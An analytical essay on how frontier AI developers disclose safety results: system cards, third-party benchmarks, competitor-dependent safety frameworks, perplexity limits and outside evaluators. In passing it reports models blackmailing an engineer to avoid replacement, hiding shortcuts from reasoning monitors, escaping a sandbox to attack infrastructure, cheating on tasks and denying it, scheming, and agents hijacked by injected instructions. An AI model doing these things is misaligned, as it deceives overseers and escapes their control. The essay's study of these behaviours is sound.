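It is easy to check whether a developer has published a report, but harder to judge the report's quality. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released a month later, had about 120, but a simple tally would count each as one report.

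Longer reports are not always more informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, covered OpenAI's latest within days of its release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), he skipped the many parts that looked as expected, and thought they had to be there "in case something goes wrong". A company that fears lawsuits has good reason to include such passages, but they make the few results that matter harder to find. Most customers and officials will never read a document this long, so they depend on people like Mowshowitz to tell them what is new.

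More seriously, developers often do not explain how they got from a test result to a conclusion about risk. For example, a developer might report in its card that a model correctly answers 60% of questions about failed laboratory experiments, while specialists average 40%, and conclude that the model would give a novice little help with a biological weapon. That may be right, since a novice might lack equipment or manual skill. But readers cannot judge the conclusion unless the developer says what score would have changed its mind and why.

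In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that assesses developers' safety claims, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He found that all three companies usually did not explain why results that often looked strong were a sign of safety, especially for biology and hacking.

The problem is worse for loss of control, because nobody has a settled way to measure it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, points out that companies do not make structured claims about this risk that others could cleanly verify or disprove. They report scores on alignment tests, but Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

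Public criticism is poorly suited to correcting this. Barak and Marks needed only a sentence to say that Grok 4 had no card, and nobody could dispute it. An expert needs several pages to show that a card's reasoning is weak, and the developer can always argue back. A company that wants to avoid criticism therefore has a stronger incentive to publish a report than to make it convincing. xAI began to publish reports, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no results on whether xAI's models could automate AI research, and no procedure that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

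### Results that embarrass the publisher

Some developers publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that, in a fictional scenario, the model usually tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Newspapers around the world covered the finding, and for a time it made Claude seem more dangerous than models whose developers had not looked for such behaviour.

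Google gave a more technical example in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts act on the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which could easily have been mistaken for an improvement. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the penalty had made the model's reasoning a worse guide to its conduct.

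Competitors can use a report like this because many developers monitor their models by reading this reasoning, and any of them could make the same mistake. The report also reveals little about how capable Gemini is, so it gives rivals no obvious reason to speed up. California's law would probably not have required Google to publish it.

A less clear-cut case is the Chinese developer MiniMax's disclosure in December 2026, when it introduced its M4 model. MiniMax reported that M4 had escaped from a sandbox and attacked the company's own infrastructure during testing and training, and that the company had strengthened its systems in response. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, also lists the company's more flattering findings that M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes and found many serious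 flaws in widely used software.

MiniMax was both admitting a security failure and advertising a powerful model. It withheld some of the model's abilities from the public version. At around the same time, DeepSeek published a policy for managing severe risks from its models. Both companies were among the nine in SemiAnalysis's count, published two months earlier. The count may have prompted them to act, but they could just as well have been responding to the Chinese government, to customers or to their own test results.

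### The same test for every model

Outside organisations can make models easier to compare by giving them all the same test. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. The company's researchers write the tests, run them on new models and publish every result, so developers cannot withhold a bad one. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so they do not end up in training data.

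*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one run, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

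Readers could not have guessed this from which developers publish system cards, because Gemini 3.8 Flash has one and xAI has published them since 2025. A company's name is not a reliable guide either. Google's more recent Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

Measuring how often a model cheats is more informative than testing whether it ever does. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. A customer who knew only that all five had cheated would have no reason to prefer one of them.

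Outsiders can also fill gaps that a developer has left. The Chinese company Z.ai reported no results on whether attackers could hijack agents that run on its GLM-5.2 model. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, measured this by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and recording how often the model carried them out.

Shared tests bring AI closer to the conditions for unravelling, because customers can trust and understand the results. A developer that scores well can advertise a credible result, and no developer can hide its score by refusing to discuss it. But outsiders usually cannot test a model before its release, or find out about an error like Google's unless the company tells them.

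Others also need to check Gray Swan's results. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models did best. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that models can't be trained on them, but this also makes the tests harder for others to repeat. Small differences, such as the one between 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for its sister model Sol, probably mean little.

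It is too early to tell whether the tracker will change what developers do. If the next Grok or Gemini Flash cheats less, the ranking may be part of the reason, but the improvement alone would not show that. Gemini 4 Neon was already doing much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash before Gray Swan had published either score.

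## Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Some developers' safety frameworks set out what the developer will do if a competitor releases a dangerous model without good safeguards, or turns out to have better safeguards than its own. Under these rules, one company's safety disclosures can change what another company requires of itself.

### How frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

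Anthropic had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies would have reasons to strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic (2026) later credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". That is fair for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months. Anthropic was also judging its own success, and the two competitors could have taken the idea from METR, which had introduced it.

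The Seoul summit is a better explanation than imitation for why the later companies published safety frameworks. Its signatories had promised to publish theirs by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR had only three frameworks to compare in August 2024. By December 2025 there were twelve, but at least eight of the twenty companies that had promised a framework still had not published one.

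The frameworks' contents also suggest limited imitation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

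The practice of naming an executive responsible for risk hardly spread. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first policy to appoint a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Two years later, Stelling and colleagues found no other company that described such a post in detail. Some companies may have had one without mentioning it, but judging by the documents, companies copied the idea of a framework more readily than its best parts.

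### OpenAI's clause

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to account for less careful competitors. The company wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed, and it would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

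The clause makes the most sense for deliberate misuse. Someone who can already get help with a weapon from an unprotected model gains little from a second one, so OpenAI could lose customers by keeping a strict safeguard that would stop few attacks.

OpenAI's rules require it to announce any adjustment, so it can't use the clause secretly without breaking them. However, OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and it may have little evidence about a competitor's safeguards. A missing system card doesn't prove that a competitor lacks them. xAI released Grok 4 without one, but its adviser said the company had run dangerous-capability tests.

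Stelling and colleagues found that several developers, not just OpenAI, measured risk relative to competitors. They warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the changes were justified.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*) if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe.

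The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the recommendations if others don't. Some safeguards still don't depend on competitors. For example, the company says it will maintain or improve its protections against its models helping people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons.

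An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) lists the company's promises about competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic would count a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

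| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
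| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The last promise gives other developers a reason to publish good safeguards, since Anthropic has said it will try to match them. But none of the promises covers the situation that worried Anthropic most, a competitor with an equally capable model and poor safeguards. In other cases, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, as it did in the summer of 2026 after its own incidents.

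Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In its view, if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

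Anthropic made this change to prepare for what competitors might do. Its explanation makes the change look like a response to peers, but Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it did not attribute the change to any particular disclosure.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were available before the trials finished. Governments had become less interested in safety, and a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of protection against theft by state hackers "currently not possible".

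Critics replied that a promise to pause is of little use if a company withdraws it when pausing would hurt the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The critics have a point, because competition was easy to foresee in 2023. Anthropic could have made its promise conditional from the start, though the promise would then have put less pressure on others to follow.

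In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause near danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios noted that several of the reviewers were already known for their concerns about advanced AI.

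The companies' earlier safety rules were firmer. Meta had written "we will stop development" of any model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. In December 2025, METR still counted Google DeepMind among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

Google DeepMind and Meta may have made these changes without copying Anthropic. OpenAI had adopted its clause ten months before Anthropic's change. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. All four companies faced similar commercial pressure, and their models were approaching thresholds that had once seemed distant.

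### An example with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each have a model that could help an attacker, and each can add a safeguard that costs 2 a month in lost business. If both add it, they stop the attacks, which is worth 5 a month to each, so each gains 3. If only one adds it, attackers use the other model. The developer with the safeguard then loses 2 and gets no benefit, while the other gains 4 by winning customers. If neither adds it, both get 0.

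If A promises to keep its safeguard whatever happens, B gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. B therefore drops it, and the attacks continue.

A conditional promise works better here. Suppose A promises to keep its safeguard only as long as B does. Over a year, B earns 36 by keeping its safeguard. If B drops it, B earns 4 a month until A finds out and drops its own, and nothing after that. B earns more by dropping its safeguard only if A takes more than nine months to notice. The sooner developers can find out what their competitors are doing, the better the rule protects the public.

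The same rule can do harm if each model is dangerous on its own. An AI agent that escapes from one company's test environment is still dangerous if another company's agents escape too. Suppose a model without safeguards has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year. If B drops its safeguards, the annual risk is 5%. If A then does the same, the risk rises to 9.75%. Under its own condition on overall risk, OpenAI should refuse to relax its safeguards here, even if it would relax them in a case of misuse.

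Developers can also lower their standards by mistake when they underestimate each other's safeguards. Suppose two developers' safeguards each score 100, and each developer wants to stay one point more protective than the other. Because companies keep some details of their safeguards secret, each underestimates the other's score by 10. A thinks B is at 90 and relaxes to 91. B then thinks A is at 81 and relaxes to 82. A now thinks B is at 72 and relaxes to 73, and both keep lowering their safeguards in this way.

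OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules differ in what happens when information is poor. OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed before it relaxes its safeguards, so it should keep them if it cannot tell. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it is free to continue without that evidence. It expects to lack enough information in many cases.

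Competitors who want Anthropic to keep those promises therefore need to publish convincing evidence of their own safety. A company's own word may not be enough, so outside checks would help. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.

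### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to guess the next token in a very large collection of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

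Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. If a model gives the correct tokens in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower number means better predictions, which usually go with a more capable model.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the latest models below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. He suggested that developers commit not to cross common limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

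On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on all frontier developers to agree to limits on how far AI can surpass people. They argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. They said OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

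On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and said he was "responding in kind" to Pachocki. This is unusually good evidence that one developer's disclosure prompted another's, because he named the disclosure he was answering and replied within two weeks. Public criticism may also have contributed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!"

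Both companies also took a risk, because a loss curve reveals a developer's progress more directly than a safety warning does, and a competitor could use it to decide whether to speed up. It is too early to tell whether either company has done so.

Kaplan mainly objected that perplexity doesn't measure what models learn later, through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

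Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models misbehave. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan suggested also tracking the finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

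A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that ability rose about half as fast among open-weight models with the same perplexity as among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading private models followed the same pattern, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less, because developers would put more effort into the later stages of training.

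Kaplan's remaining objection was that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would need to read companies' training methods and data to detect subtler tricks.

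Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit if a reasonable third party oversees it. They worry more that, while the limit is in force, companies would keep discovering better training methods that they could not fully use. A company that broke the agreement could then very quickly catch up to where it would have been without a limit. In the two-developer example, this would be like raising the reward for dropping the safeguard to more than 4, so competitors would have to notice a violation even sooner.

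## Sharing results in private and testing each other's models

A developer that does not want to publish a test result can still share it in confidence with competitors, a government or an outside evaluator. In Ding's model, a confidential channel let developers warn defenders without prompting a rival to speed up. Existing and proposed channels differ in who receives the information and how much the public learns.

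| Channel | Who tells whom | Who can act on it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies tell one another | Other members | That members share information, but no details |
| Government testing | Developers give government institutes access to models, and the institutes report back | The developer and officials | What the institute or the developer decides to publish |
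| Coordinated disclosure (a proposal) | Developers and researchers tell a government coordinator, who alerts defenders | Agencies and companies that can reduce the danger | Possibly the finding, after defenders have had time to respond |
| Cross-testing | Two developers test each other's models | Both developers | The results both publish |
| Embedded evaluators | A developer opens its internal systems to outsiders | The developer | The evaluators' report, after any redactions |

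### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to share certain safety information with one another. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, this covers vulnerabilities, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate a model. Members may also share information about "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons.

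About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum said the exchanges had supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but it named no company, fault or repair, so outsiders must rely on an industry body's account of whether the agreement changed anyone's conduct. The Future of Life Institute had already noted in 2025 that it was unclear how members used the agreement, and it found no public sign that xAI shared such information with other companies.

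The agreement may not cover incidents like those of July 2026. None of its categories clearly includes a badly isolated test environment, and the Forum's update describes incident reporting as a separate system that is still emerging. Anthropic, a member, acted on OpenAI's public report. OpenAI published that report so soon after discovering its own role that a private warning would have made little difference.

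In an issue brief on information sharing and incidents, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer rules and protections to encourage companies to share more. It also described how a developer might voluntarily brief a government agency on a new ability or on early red-teaming results.

### Government testing

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States test some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

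These tests have changed what developers do. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had restructured part of its safeguards because of a jailbreak that government testers found. Both companies were responding to tests of their own models. Competitors could learn from the findings only because OpenAI and Anthropic published them, and companies have an obvious reason to publicise flaws they fixed quickly.

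The institutes cannot make a developer wait. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. OpenAI also had no obligation to act on the institute's results.

Some developers have also promised to alert governments to risks from their models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to notify the US government if a model needed protection beyond the second of its safety levels. Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to share" information about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. The institute found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

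### A proposed clearing house

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed a more organised system for warning governments. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker and waits for a fix before telling the public.

If a developer discovered before release that its model could break into the control systems of power stations, it would send its evidence to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would decide whether the report was important and pass it to a working group of agencies responsible for that kind of danger. The agencies could then use the model to find and repair weak systems before attackers knew what it could do. Outside researchers could also report to the coordinator, and the law could make some reports compulsory.

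The main advantage over the Forum's agreement is that someone would have the job of responding. O'Brien and colleagues found that no agency was clearly responsible for some newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act on their own. They also expected trouble with definitions, because many of the experts they interviewed thought terms like "dual-use capability" (an ability useful for both protection and attack) were too vague. Companies afraid of liability might then send the coordinator too many trivial reports, while others might stay silent because they were unsure the law would protect them.

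Their plan asked Congress to appoint the coordinator and to strengthen reporting rules from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Anthropic did something similar on its own with Project Glasswing, but chose the defenders itself.

Competitors may still learn of a developer's lead when its report is confidential, whereas in Ding's model confidentiality hides the lead from them. O'Brien and colleagues wanted other AI developers to receive an overview of dangerous capabilities so that they could take precautions, and Forum members can tell one another about capabilities of concern. In both cases, the competitors most able to speed up would be among the first to know.

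Kolt and colleagues would reduce this problem by sending details of training runs to governments only. Other developers would receive information about risks, safeguards and incidents, including near misses, but only if they contributed information of their own, which would give them a reason to take part. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds of information overlap. For example, a new method of making a model behave well may also make it a better product.

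### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They published the results on 27 August, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests.

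All the models were already public, so the results revealed little about either company's unreleased work. This lowered the commercial risk for both companies, but customers were already exposed to any danger the companies found.

OpenAI (2025) reported four groups of results:

- **Conflicting instructions.** Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores on a test of whether a user could trick the model into revealing a secret password. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 when a user's request conflicted with the instructions of whoever had set up the system.
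- **Jailbreaks.** OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored somewhat lower than o3 and o4-mini, and were most vulnerable to harmful requests phrased as questions about the past.
- **Invented facts.** When they could not search the internet, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more.
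- **Scheming.** OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each to see whether a model would misbehave and lie about it. In one, an agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then had a strong reason to use it. The models that schemed least were o3 and Sonnet 4, and there was almost no overall difference between the two companies.

OpenAI's account also shows how easily a company can misjudge a competitor's model. An automated grader scored the jailbreak answers and made more mistakes with Claude, often marking a tactful refusal as a failure. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that these errors caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's own reasoning models. If the scheming scenarios were biased, they probably favored Claude, since OpenAI had developed nearly all of them to expose weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning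 models. OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. A company has no commercial reason to exaggerate such a result. By contrast, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were the most likely to comply with harmful requests, including requests about terrorist attacks and biological weapons, eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reported.

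There is little evidence that the exercise changed either company's models. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic had identified several weaknesses, but that these mostly matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. It said its next model, GPT-5, flattered users less and was harder to misuse, and credited a new training method for part of the improvement. GPT-5 came out in early August, about a month after the tests ended, so OpenAI had probably done most of that work before then. The clearest effect was on testing. OpenAI said the exercise had led it to re-examine some of its own tests, and that Anthropic had tried its models in situations OpenAI did not usually test, such as ones where a model could report wrongdoing.

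The exercise also depended on two competitors staying on good terms. Soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, though both companies said this was unrelated to the exercise, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

OpenAI suggested that shared testing tools would make future rounds easier, but the companies do not appear to have published a second exchange. Researchers at Anthropic have continued to test other companies' models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a project that included staff of Anthropic and AISI, describes frontier models sabotaging code and helping with fraud. A company can test any model on the market, but it needs the competitor's help to turn off the external safeguards.

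### Do competitors learn more from public reports?

In September 2026 Ajeya Cotra argued that AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish, because employees find it socially and legally difficult to give competitors detailed information in private. She writes that a private programme for sharing evidence between companies has been "tried and it's very difficult in practice". Researchers at AI companies often tell her that they read competitors' papers and system cards to learn how to train or monitor their own models, but complain that these documents leave out the details they would need to repeat the work.

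Cotra's larger aim is common safety standards, which she thinks companies cannot agree on until each knows what the others do and how well it works. Publication would also let scientists outside the industry take part in setting them. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but gain less from faster development than company employees, so they might favour stricter standards. If evaluators published their evidence, other scientists could also judge whether an investigation was careful or lenient towards the company.

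Her evidence about how companies learn comes largely from conversations, and she works for METR, whose investigations would be more valuable if companies accepted her argument. But events in 2026 support her, since OpenAI's publications prompted Anthropic to search its test records and to release its loss curve. There is no known example as clear from the private channels, partly because outsiders might never hear about it if a Forum member fixed a serious weakness after a confidential warning.

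Confidentiality is easiest to justify for information that would immediately help an attacker. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and publishing it before they have fixed the weakness would put all of them at risk. Sharing the Forum's collections of jailbreaks privately therefore makes sense. Confidentiality also lets a developer give a government agency details of an unreleased model without alerting its competitors.

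Most of what Cotra wants published is less dangerous. For example, OpenAI's admission that it had missed internal warnings in May gave attackers little to use. Monitoring methods are harder to classify, because competitors would need the same details that help attackers. A company could publish how often its monitors miss dangerous behaviour and share the exact monitoring rules privately.

Private sharing would also keep the public from knowing whether companies had acted on what they learned. If a company ignored a competitor's warning, the two companies might be the only ones who knew.

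### Evaluators inside companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually in its offices, and has roughly the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) identifies METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 as the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was the second.

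An evaluator who tests a model from outside the company can learn how it responds to prompts, but not whether anyone reads the alerts when it misbehaves. Evaluators embedded in the company can ask the staff and look at the alerts. They can also follow up on unexpected findings without negotiating access to each new document.

Access in the first two cases was still limited. At OpenAI, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine data from the affected infrastructure. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

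Since then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not others do. Sam Altman then promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. This may have been a response to Amodei, but OpenAI had already let outsiders in that summer. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

What the public and competitors learn from outside testing depends on the developer's terms. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI let outside testers publish freely if they tested a released model independently. Those who tested a model before release were bound by a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and OpenAI could ask for redactions.

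METR got more freedom for its 2026 joint report on four developers' internal models. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but none had editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. A company could therefore keep a damaging fact out of the report but could not rewrite METR's conclusion, though readers would then have to take more of that conclusion on trust.

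Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. A developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to follow. Similarly, in October 2025 METR published its advice on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, together with the company's follow-up. Publishing the advice and the follow-up makes it much easier to see whether an outside review changed anything.

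Evaluators who visit several companies could also help spread safety practices. They cannot repeat one company's secrets to another, but someone who has seen a monitoring system fail at one company will know what to check at the next.

It is less clear how independent evaluators can be when companies choose whether to admit them. METR discloses that several developers have given it model access and free usage, which it relies on for some of its research. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports broader doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. A legal duty to admit evaluators would make it harder for a company to shut out a critical one altogether. From 2028, Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's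 *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), but the companies will still choose their auditors.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

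OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not describe the violations or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

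The researchers disputed this in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove that access. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI models can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

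They also denied leaking concerns, which The Information had published in September, about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Korbak and Wang reported different accusations, which is consistent both with OpenAI's claim that there were several violations and with the company having looked for separate grounds to remove people it found inconvenient. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case, but without them outsiders cannot check whether the rules it enforced were reasonable.

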